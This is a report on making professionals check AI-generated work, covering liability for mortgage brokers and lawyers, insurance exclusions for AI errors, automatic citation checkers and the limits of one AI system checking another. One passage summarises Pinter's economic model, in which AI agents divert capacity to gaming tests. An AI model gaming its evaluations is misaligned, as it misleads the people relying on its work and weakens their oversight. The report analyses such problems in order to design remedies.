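Deloitte's errors were found because the report was public and one reader knew the field. Auditors' working papers are confidential, so no outside reader can check an audit this way. If an AI tool invented a contract term and the auditor relied on it, only a colleague or an inspector would be likely to find out. Inspectors would be more likely to catch such errors if they compared a few AI summaries from each audit they review with the original contracts.

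## Choosing liability rules, penalties and minimum standards

In the two-broker market, brokers who have stopped checking start again only if leaving a file unchecked costs them more than $180 on average. A regulator who wants to reach that figure with fines has to allow for how rarely a broker pays one:

penalty per traced error = $180 ÷ (error rate × share of errors traced to the broker)

The earlier example assumed that lenders trace 30% of errors. Suppose they trace only 5%. If 5% of files contain an error, one unchecked file in 400 leads to a penalty, so the penalty has to be $72,000.

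| Files with an error | Errors traced to the broker | Penalty needed per traced error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | $72,000 |
| 5% | 30% | $12,000 |
| 5% | 50% | $7,200 |
| 2% | 5% | $180,000 |
| 2% | 50% | $18,000 |

A $72,000 penalty for an error that does $10,000 of harm is less harsh than it looks, because the broker pays nothing for 19 out of 20 errors. To bear all the harm, the broker would have to pay $200,000 per traced error. Ordinary damages, which only compensate the victim for the $10,000, would cost the broker an average of $25 per unchecked file.

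If re-checks raise the share traced to 50%, a penalty of $7,200 is enough. Even if each re-check finds every error, this requires re-checking about 47% of files, chosen at random. At $100 per re-check, that averages $47 for every file in the market. Concentrating on the riskiest files would cost less.

A more accurate AI tool requires a larger penalty. If the error rate falls to 2% and lenders still trace 5% of errors, the penalty has to rise to $180,000. A fine that was large enough with the old tool may then be too small, even though a check that costs $100 still prevents $200 of harm on average.

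Large penalties also fall on careful brokers, because real checks miss some errors. If a check catches 80% of them, the penalty has to be about $82,000, and a broker who checks everything still pays an average of $41 a file in penalties. Penalising only brokers who failed to check would avoid this and bring the penalty back to $72,000, but someone would then have to establish who checked.

### Firms that cannot pay

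A small brokerage couldn't pay most of these penalties in full. A broker with $20,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so the expected penalty is at most $50 per unchecked file whether the fine is $72,000 or $720,000. A broker who skips the checks on 50 files also has an 88% chance of paying nothing. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms bear rare, very large losses so that reckless firms can't outcompete safe ones, but those are the losses small firms are least able to cover.

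Better tracing still gives such a broker a reason to check, because the prospect of losing $20,000 makes checking pay once lenders trace 18% of errors. Suspending the broker's licence can also work, because it takes away future income as well as savings. But a regulator should hesitate to do that over a single error, since even a careful broker will eventually miss one.

### Whether the professional or the AI developer should pay

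The company that made the tool usually has more money than a small broker, and it can make the tool more accurate. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, compare making the developer liable with making the professional liable. One of their examples is a lawyer who asks an AI system whether to settle a case or go to trial. Settling is safe and earns nothing extra. A trial earns the lawyer V but has a probability q of going badly, which does harm H to the client. Three other terms matter:

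- Accuracy (ρ) is the chance that the AI's answer rests on sound information. If it doesn't, the answer is no better than a coin toss, so a tool with an accuracy of 50% is right 75% of the time.
- Reputation (d) is what the lawyer loses when the client comes to harm, no matter who pays the damages. It includes any concern the lawyer has for the client.
- Supervision cost (k) is the cost of checking the answer. A check catches a hallucination with probability m.

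Let L be the lawyer's total loss if the trial goes badly. L is H + d if the lawyer is liable and only d if the developer is. When the AI recommends a trial and checking is cheap enough to be useful at all, the lawyer stops checking once accuracy rises above

(m(qL − V) − k) ÷ (m(qL − V) − k + 2(1 − q)k)

A larger L raises this limit, so making the lawyer liable leads to more checking. In the paper's numerical example, V and d are 4, H is 20, q is 30%, m is 80% and k is 0.2. If liable, the lawyer checks when the tool's accuracy is between 14% and 89%. Below that range, the tool is too inaccurate to justify a trial, and above it, an error is too unlikely to be worth looking for. If the developer is liable, the lawyer goes to trial whenever the tool recommends it, without checking, because a reputational loss of 4 is too small to make checking worthwhile.

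If the lawyer is liable, the developer has no reason to improve the tool, because customers can't observe its accuracy and so won't pay more for a promise to raise it. A liable developer improves the tool until a little more accuracy would cost as much as the damages it avoids. Those damages are qH ÷ 2 for each unit of accuracy if the lawyer doesn't check, and (1 − m) times that if the lawyer does, because the lawyer catches most of the hallucinations. A lawyer who becomes better at checking can therefore end up with a worse tool.

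The next table applies the paper's formulas to the same illustration. Joint profit is what the lawyer and developer earn together after paying for all the harm, so it also measures the benefit to society.

| Accuracy before any improvement | Joint profit if the lawyer is liable | Joint profit if the developer is liable | Accuracy if the developer is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 (lawyer checks) | 0 (tool not sold) | Tool not sold |
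| 50% | 1.12 (lawyer checks) | 0.99 | 63% |
| 80% | 2.04 (lawyer checks) | 2.19 | 89% |
| 90% | 2.36 (no checks) | 2.60 | 98% |

Making the lawyer liable is better until the tool's initial accuracy reaches about 65%. Above that, making the developer liable is better, because the improvement in the tool outweighs the loss of the lawyer's checks. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as AI improves, and that making the professional liable can be better only if it leads to checking.

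Better technology can also end checks that are still worthwhile. Suppose the lawyer cares much more about reputation, so that d is 15, and the developer is liable. The lawyer then checks until accuracy reaches 42%, although checking remains worthwhile for society until 95%. If accuracy rises from 40% to 45%, the lawyer stops checking. The developer would then owe more in damages than the lawyer would pay for the tool, so it would do better not to sell it.

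A compromise is to make the developer pay only if the professional checked. This encourages professionals to check, but not always to act on what they find. If nobody can prove what a check found and reputation matters little, a professional may find a hallucination and follow the AI's advice anyway, because having checked is enough to make the developer pay.

### What the choice between them leaves open

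The conflict between checking output and improving the tool arises because customers can't see how accurate it is. De Chiara and colleagues show that if accuracy were public, making the professional liable would produce both the right amount of checking and the right investment in accuracy. The developer could then charge for a better tool. A regulator that publishes reliable error rates may therefore not need to make developers liable.

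Tsoy reaches a similar result in the model of competing firms that use one supplier's AI. The firms in this model know how much safety work the supplier has done before they agree on a fee. Splitting the existing liability between the firms and the supplier then changes neither side's profits nor the amount of safety work, because the supplier charges a higher fee to offset its share.

De Chiara and colleagues model one expert with no rivals, and find that a fully liable professional checks exactly as much as is best for society. This result doesn't hold in the two-broker market, where at an error rate of 1.5% even brokers who pay for all the harm stop checking to answer faster. The model also has only one developer, so it can't show whether rival developers would compete on accuracy.

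Every victim in the model also receives full compensation. But if lenders trace only 5% of errors, a developer who pays ordinary damages has only 5% of the incentive to improve the tool that full compensation would create. The paper acknowledges that the best rule would change if either side couldn't pay. It cites Hay and Spier, who suggest making a manufacturer pay whatever its customers can't. That looks sensible for a small broker with a large software supplier, since the broker still has savings to lose.

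Legal AI vendors pass liability by contract to the law firms that use their tools, and negligence suits don't name the vendors, according to the AI insurance specialist Testudo, cited in Insurance Insider's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks*. This gives the firms a strong reason to check the output, but gives the vendors less reason to improve the tools.

### Minimum standards for tools and for checks

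A regulator can also require a minimum level of safety. Tsoy considers such a rule for the firms that sell to customers and for the supplier of their AI model. Suppose each firm wants 100 units of safety training in total and the supplier provides 40. Each firm then adds 60.

If the regulator requires 120 units in each firm's finished product, each firm adds 80 and safety improves. If it instead requires the supplier to provide 70, each firm cuts its contribution to 30, and the total stays at 100. The supplier's minimum raises total safety only if it is above 100. A lower minimum can still save money, because the supplier does the work once for all its customers instead of each customer doing it separately.

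Neither rule reduces total safety in the model, but both reduce profits when they are strict. Firms may stop using AI if their minimum standard is too high, and the supplier may leave the market if its own is too high. Larger fines for accidents have a similar drawback. Subsidies for safety work raise both safety and profits, but somebody has to pay for them.

These results assume perfect enforcement, which is a big assumption in a market where nobody can see the checks. They also concern the training of the AI model, so a broker whose tool met Tsoy's standard could still send out every file unchecked.

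A standard for checking would address the problem more directly, and would be easier to enforce than it looks. Suppose a rule requires brokers to get a bank's confirmation of income for every file prepared with AI, and an inspector looks for it in 2% of files. A fine of $9,000 for each missing confirmation makes the expected penalty $180 per unchecked file. The fine can be much smaller than $72,000 because it applies even when an unchecked file contains no error, as is the case for 95% of them.

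This matters most for brokers with few assets. An inspector can make the broker with $20,000 check by looking for missing confirmations in fewer than 1% of files. Getting the same broker to check by looking for errors instead would take random re-checks of about 14% of files. The inspector also has to ask the bank whether the confirmations are real, or brokers will learn to fake them.

The fine for a missing confirmation doesn't have to rise when the tool improves. But the rule would still require checks after they were no longer worthwhile, which in the example happens when the error rate falls to 1%. The regulator could let a broker stop checking a type of file once enough error-free re-checks showed that the error rate for those files was below 1%, and reinstate the requirement when the tool changed.

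A minimum standard makes all firms increase their checking together. Pinter finds that this does not necessarily make people better off, because it also raises wages.

A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification makes people better off. Firms have slightly less AI capacity, but their AI agents divert less of it to gaming tests, so useful output stays about the same. The risk of an economy-wide loss falls, because in the model this risk depends on how much capacity agents divert.

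Pinter's result suggests asking firms to shift some resources from using AI to extra checking. For brokers, that might mean taking on AI-prepared files no faster than their staff can check them. But a tool that misreads a payslip isn't optimizing for a test score. A rule for one trade would also affect wages too little to be a reason for opposing it.

### When insurance premiums reward checking

Insurance can provide the money to pay a penalty, but it can also remove the reason to check. Suppose every broker insures against the $72,000 penalty and pays the same premium. A broker who skips a check then loses almost nothing, because the insurer pays. Even if the broker pays the first $10,000 of each claim, an unchecked file costs the broker only $25 on average.

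If the insurer charges $180 more for each unchecked file, a broker with 50 files a year saves $9,000 in premiums by checking them all. The surcharge would influence even the broker with $20,000 in assets, who could not pay $72,000 but would notice a $9,000 difference.

The insurer has to find out which brokers check AI output. It can't do this quickly from claims alone, because a broker who skips all 50 checks has an error traced to them only about once every eight years. An insurer could instead require access to a random sample of files as a condition of cover. It has more reason than a borrower to examine the files, and it can compare many brokers.

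Seven of 13 insurers of lawyers reported more AI-related claims over the past year, according to a survey by the insurance broker EPIC, described in Snape (2026), *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*. (E&O, or errors and omissions, insurance pays when a client sues over a professional's mistake.) EPIC's Eileen Garczynski says that in earlier years insurers asked law firms about AI but weren't seeing claims.

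The survey doesn't show that lawyers have become less careful. Another survey that Snape cites found that the share of legal professionals using generative AI for work rose from 31% to 69% in a year, so claims could have risen even if lawyers checked more of their work. Research by Everywhen, reported in Actuarial Post's *AI overtakes traditional concerns as the biggest PI risk*, ranks AI mistakes as the biggest professional indemnity risk facing businesses, but it measures opinion rather than claims.

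There seems to be no published evidence that insurers charge firms less for checking AI output. Asking about AI on an application form is a start, but a firm that doesn't check can still describe an excellent checking policy. Insurers would learn more by asking for the results of re-checks.

### When exclusions leave victims unpaid

An insurer that can't price a risk may refuse to cover it. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that for years, ordinary policies paid for AI losses because they didn't mention AI, an arrangement lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard US general liability forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Those forms mainly concern injury, property damage and advertising, so the wording of errors and omissions (E&O) policies matters more to a broker or lawyer.

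As Lyons points out, insurers have good reason to be cautious, because one faulty AI system can produce thousands of identical claims. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 brokers who skip their checks. If their errors are independent, it can expect about 125 claims a year and will nearly always get between 100 and 150. If all the brokers use the same tool and an update makes it misread a common type of payslip, the insurer could face many times that number at once, and it has little past data for estimating how likely that is.

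Accounts differ on how far AI exclusions have spread in professional cover. *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (Jeziorski, 2026) describes insurers rapidly adding sweeping exclusions to errors and omissions (E&O) and other policies at renewal. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) also reports that exclusions are spreading. According to Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, the insurer Berkley has applied an "absolute" exclusion, which removes cover for any claim involving AI, to its E&O products.

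An insurance broker quoted in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms* says the vast majority of law firms' policies have no express AI exclusion. Insurance Insider likewise found that exclusions weren't widespread, although brokers had seen some sweeping ones on lawyers' policies and expected more. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) says most insurers still don't mention AI in their policies, which leaves room for disputes over claims. Exclusions are probably growing from a low base, but nobody seems to have counted them across the market.

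Even a policy without an AI exclusion may not pay. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) warns that an insurer could argue that a professional who relied on unverified AI output did not provide a "professional service". Cover is also splitting between types of policy, and the law firm Fenwick warns of gaps that no single policy fills. But United Policyholders' *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* argues that courts read exclusions narrowly and won't enforce one that defeats the purpose of the policy.

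When liability insurance excludes AI errors, a firm with plenty of assets has a reason to check AI output, because it must pay for its own errors. The exclusion gives a firm with few assets much less reason to check, and it can leave clients uncompensated. If an AI error costs a client a $500,000 claim and the law firm has only $50,000, the client loses $450,000 that insurance might have paid.

An absolute exclusion also treats careful and careless users of AI alike, so it gives firms a reason to avoid AI or hide their use of it. Excluding only unchecked output would reward checking, but the clients of careless firms would still go unpaid. A professional body could instead require policies that pay the victim first and let the insurer recover the money from a firm that didn't check. Small firms often couldn't repay the insurer, so it would have good reason to inspect their work beforehand.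 Premiums would probably rise, and some firms might be unable to get cover.

### Which remedy fits which failure

A regulator who picks a remedy before finding out why AI output goes unchecked can easily make things worse. For example, larger fines won't make a broker with no assets check more carefully, and making the AI developer liable can lead a lawyer to stop checking.

| Why work goes unchecked | Remedy that fits | Main weakness |
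|---|---|---|
| Nobody traces errors to the firm | More re-checks and shared records, then larger penalties | Random re-checks are expensive |
| The firm can't pay | Compulsory insurance with premiums that depend on checking | The insurer has to inspect files |
| Faster rivals win the customers | A minimum standard for all firms, with inspections | May require checks that are no longer worthwhile |
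| The firm trusts the tool too much | Error rates from re-checks of the firm's own files | Does little for firms that already know the risk |
| The client wants a lenient checker | Someone else chooses and pays the checker | Somebody has to run and fund the scheme |
| The check costs more than the harm it prevents | None | The error rate or the stakes may rise later |

If the AI tool itself is poor and buyers can't tell, publishing its error rates or making its developer liable suits the problem better than any option in the table, because the developer can fix an error once for all users.

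Several of these failures can occur together. The broker with a 15% liability share would need a 20% share to check if it had no rivals, and more than 36% to start checking when a rival wins business by skipping checks. A regulator who raised the share to 25% would fix the liability problem, but neither broker would start checking. A rule that made both brokers check would then work, and both would have reason to accept it, since at a 25% share each earns $10,000 if both check and $8,750 if neither does.

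## Making checks cheaper and faster

A check costs a broker money and takes time, during which a faster rival can win the customer. A new tool may reduce only the cost or only the delay. An AI system might lower the cost by doing most of the reading but still leave the broker waiting two days for a bank to call back. A data service might return results in seconds but cost as much as the person it replaced.

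### Separating the cost of a check from the delay

In the two-broker market, let c be the cost of a check and n the number of files, out of 100, that a broker wins by being the only one to skip checks. With x again the expected penalty for an unchecked file, both brokers keep checking if

50 × (300 − c) ≥ n × (300 − x), which means x ≥ 300 − 50 × (300 − c) ÷ n

With a $100 check and 70 files for the faster broker, x must be at least 300 − 10,000 ÷ 70, or $157. If the check costs $20 but takes as long, the threshold is 300 − 14,000 ÷ 70, or $100. If the check is instant but still costs $100, skipping it wins no extra files, so n is 50 and the threshold equals the cost of the check, again $100. An instant $20 check lowers the threshold to $20.

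| Type of check | Both keep checking if x is at least | Brokers who both skip start checking if x is above |
|---|---|---|
| $100, slow | $157 | $180 |
| $20, slow | $100 | $132 |
| $100, instant | $100 | $100 |
| $20, instant | $20 | $20 |

Where brokers have already stopped checking, removing the delay helps more than cutting the cost to $20. Removing the delay also matters more for the broker with a 15% liability share, whose expected penalty is $75. An instant check would be worthwhile for that broker at any cost up to $75, while a slow one wouldn't be even if it were free, because the threshold would still be $86.

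A cheaper automatic check is less useful if it misses more errors, because the broker still pays for the errors it misses. If the slow $20 check caught only 60% of errors, both brokers would keep checking when 50 × (280 − 0.4x) ≥ 70 × (300 − x), which raises the threshold for x from $100 to $140.

### How an automatic citation checker works

A citation checker first extracts each reference from the brief, along with any quotation and the claim the case is supposed to support. It looks up the volume and page number in a database of court opinions and compares the case name. If the case exists, the checker searches the opinion for the quotation. Finally, a language model assesses whether the opinion supports the claim.

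Liu and colleagues also tested how well AI systems do this. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, inserted errors into half of them, and added 300 AI-written summaries of cases. The errors were of five types: nonexistent cases, real citations with the wrong case name, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misrepresented content. Five models ran in the researchers' own software, which let them search the free database CourtListener and the web for up to 30 steps per excerpt. The sixth system was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Opus 4.8. The table gives results for three of the six systems on the 390 test excerpts.

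| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent cases caught | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Wrong case names caught | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Wrong page numbers caught | 53% | 19% | 4% |
| Altered quotations caught | 95% | 79% | 72% |
| Misrepresented content caught | 83% | 60% | 66% |
| All errors caught | 84% | 67% | 63% |
| Flags that were false alarms | 59% | 83% | 24% |

The other three models caught between 41% and 65% of all errors. Access to the databases helped a lot, since GPT-5 caught only 58% without it. Some of the remaining mistakes came from the data. About a fifth of the opinions the systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which often come from commercial publishers. The test set also contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Gemini flagged 87 of them as false, GPT-5 33 and Claude Code 14.

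A lawyer has to look into every flag, so false alarms affect the cost of the check. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark were wrong. At the same rates of error, a brief with 19 good citations and one bad one would get about eight flags from GPT-5 and two from Claude Code. If each takes 15 minutes of reading at $300 an hour, the lawyer would spend about $630 or $140, compared with $1,500 for reading all 20 cases. But GPT-5 would miss the bad citation 16% of the time and Claude Code 37%. (This is a rough estimate, because one citation can attract several flags.)

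GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and some of its failures look fixable. In the error types that Liu and colleagues examined closely, 37% of its misses occurred because it ran out of steps. But the excerpts were short, with a median of two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000.

Other tests from 2026 measure how well models judge whether a case supports a claim. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of New York opinions and 3,396 short claims about them. The best model was right 97% of the time. On average, the models accepted 4% of claims that the opinion contradicted but 15% of claims that it didn't address. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, 14 model configurations caught at least 93% of citations to an unrelated case. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they caught only 37% to 61% of the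 errors in court opinions. They often missed these errors because the wrong page was on the same topic. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged 4% of the valid citations in those opinions but caught the fewest wrong pages, while GPT-4o caught the most and wrongly flagged 35%.

Running the models is already a tiny part of the cost of a check. In Demir's test of choosing a case's holding, the most expensive model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cost 66 cents per 1,000 questions. Demir also tried accepting its answer only if a cheap "decision model", which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose the same one. This cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of items, but raised the share of items sent to a person unnecessarily from 3.0% to 12.7%. That is about one extra unnecessary review for each wrong citation avoided. At the lawyer's rate, the review costs roughly $80, which is small compared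 with most sanctions.

### Confirming income with a bank or tax office

Source verification, the remedy for forged documents, can use bank data that the borrower agrees to share. The bank sends the transactions directly to the broker or lender, so the borrower never handles them. Software can then compare the salary payments with the payslips. In Australia, banks share this data through the Consumer Data Right, a government-regulated system for sharing customers' data between companies.

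This catches altered balances and invented salary payments. It can also expose fake payslips that look genuine because they were made with real payroll software. Martin reports that some would-be fraudsters pay for payroll subscriptions to produce these payslips, and that brokers catch them by comparing the payslips with bank statements and tax records.

The Consumer Data Right doesn't include tax records, which would be especially useful for self-employed borrowers, who have no employer to call. In July, bankers asked a Senate committee to change this (Switzer, 2026, *The ATO and your bank are about to get cosy*). Westpac's Damien Macrae said the bank had "a verification issue" rather than trouble deciding on loans, and that tax data would make verification faster. The tax office and the Treasury had not decided. In November, the Mortgage & Finance Association of Australia was still pressing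 for access (Tchetchenian, 2026, *MFAA presses Treasury to bring ATO data into CDR*). The association wants the data to be available from a broker's first fact-finding meeting with a client. This would reduce the delay, because the broker could confirm the client's income while collecting the rest of the application.

Bank data still can't expose staged salary payments. A friend's company might pay the borrower $8,000 a month for a job that doesn't exist, and the borrower hands the money back in cash. Tax data makes this scheme more expensive but doesn't rule it out. If the company has to pay the tax office $2,000 a month to make the job look real, a year's history costs $24,000, which may seem worthwhile to someone seeking a $1 million loan. To expose the scheme, somebody has to ask what the company does and who owns it. A borrower may also share one account and leave out another that shows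 repayments on a second loan.

### When one AI system checks another

Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to verify AI is a tempting shortcut that produces false confidence, because AI systems share blind spots. Models learn from much the same text, so when one generates a plausible but false statement, another may fail to flag it. A firm that treats two such systems as independent will overestimate how many errors they catch together.

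Suppose 50 of 1,000 files contain an error and an AI checker misses 30% of errors, or 15. If a second checker misses 30% independently, only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the errors get past both, or 4.5. If it misses exactly the same ones, all 15 remain. In between, the share that both miss is

0.3² + ρ × 0.3 × 0.7

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With ρ at 0.39, 17% get past both, or 8.6 errors. The second checker catches 70% of errors in general but only 43% of those that the first one missed.

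*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) extends this calculation to longer chains of checks by assuming that some errors are harder to catch than others. The next table applies Han's formula to the 50 errors.

| Number of AI checks | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left if ρ is 0.39 | Errors left if misses are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
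| 2 | 4.5 | 8.6 | 15 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 15 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 15 |

After five checks, a firm that assumed the checks were independent would underestimate the remaining errors by a factor of about 30. Each extra check also stops some files that have nothing wrong with them, and Han shows that this can make further checks harmful beyond a certain point.

The 0.39 correlation comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were worth about two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one. The task resembles testing whether a case supports a claim, but Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the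 shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. The correlation could be lower for errors such as a miscalculated income.

Demir and Canbaz suggest combining models to reduce errors. In their legal data, all seven models were wrong on only eight of 3,396 claims, though there would almost certainly have been no such claims if the models' errors were independent. At least four of the seven were wrong on 158 claims, so a majority vote could get that many wrong, while the best model alone got about 100 wrong. Combining the models works better if a claim goes to a person whenever any model flags it. At most eight unsupported claims would then get through, but the model that flags claims most readily would by itself wrongly flag 11% of the supported ones.

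Choosing a different developer's model probably helps a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models, so the correlation may grow as AI improves. Cheap decision models may also share errors with language models. They halved the wrong citations in Demir's test, but in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), ordinary language models scoring work against set criteria repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

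A checker can also miss errors even if it shares none of the writer's biases. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) points out that a strong model's mistakes are subtle, so even an unrelated checker catches fewer of them. A firm that upgrades its drafting tool should therefore retest its checker on the new tool's errors.

Han recommends changing the source of evidence instead of adding more checks of the same kind. Even a fairly weak model can catch invented citations if it has access to a court database, because the check does not depend on whether a case sounds plausible. Bank records can expose a forged salary in the same way. An auditor who doubts an AI summary of a contract can ask the customer on the other side to confirm the terms. No such record shows whether a real case supports an argument, so a person still has to do some of the reading.

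### Who should pay for checks and run them

Once a complete database of court opinions exists, each additional lookup costs almost nothing. But Liu and colleagues report that commercial providers charge up to $100 per query, so looking up 20 citations could cost up to $2,000. Lawyers with a subscription pay much less per lookup. People without lawyers often can't afford a subscription, and much of the benefit of their checks would go to judges and opponents. Catalini and colleagues argue that verification infrastructure should be treated as a public good, and citation lookups are a good candidate.

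Canada already has something close to this. CanLII, a free database of judgments from all Canadian courts, belongs to a non-profit that the country's law societies maintain. A Canadian tribunal could therefore say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search". A US equivalent could charge lawyers through their bar dues or add a small amount to filing fees. If it cost $5 million a year and courts received a million briefs, each would need to contribute $5, compared with the $200 that a manual lookup costs in the earlier example. (The $5 million and the million briefs are invented.)

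Courts could automatically look up the cases cited in a brief when someone files it. Every filer, including people without lawyers, would get the same check, and no lawyer could save time or money by skipping it. Judges and opponents would learn that a case was fake before wasting hours on it.

Courts shouldn't reject briefs automatically, though, at least with today's free data. CourtListener couldn't find about 10% of the citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected. If those failures fell at random, 88% of honest briefs with 20 citations would have at least one citation that the lookup couldn't find. A better system would show the filer which citations it couldn't confirm and ask for a copy of each opinion or a working link. Courts also shouldn't base any automatic decision on the AI's judgement of whether a case supports the argument, because that judgement is wrong too often.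 Clerks could use it to choose which cases to read first.

A court-run check might make lawyers less careful. A lawyer who knows that the court will catch invented citations before anyone imposes a penalty has little reason to check for them. That does no harm if the court's lookup is just as good, but a lawyer might also take a clean report as a reason not to read the cases. The court should therefore state in its report that it checked only whether the cases exist, and the lawyer who signs the filing should remain responsible for the rest.

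For mortgages, the lender is best placed to run the income check because it can refuse any application that arrives without the bank's data. If the data go straight to the lender, a broker can't alter them or save time by skipping the check. The broker should see them too, preferably at the first meeting, so they can ask about a strange employer before anyone has spent days on the file. Leo Gagic of the Finance Brokers Association of Australia told Martin that brokers shouldn't have to "carry the burden alone". He has a fair point about cost, but a lender's check doesn't replace the broker's questions.

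Brokers can take their files to a less demanding lender, but if the check takes seconds, few have a reason to unless their clients have something to hide. The lender could still lose honest business if borrowers find giving consent a nuisance. Regulators or the big loan buyers would prevent that by holding lenders to the same requirement. Some borrowers will refuse to share their data, or their bank won't be able to send it. The lender then needs a slower check, such as calling the employer, and should watch whether particular brokers use it unusually often.
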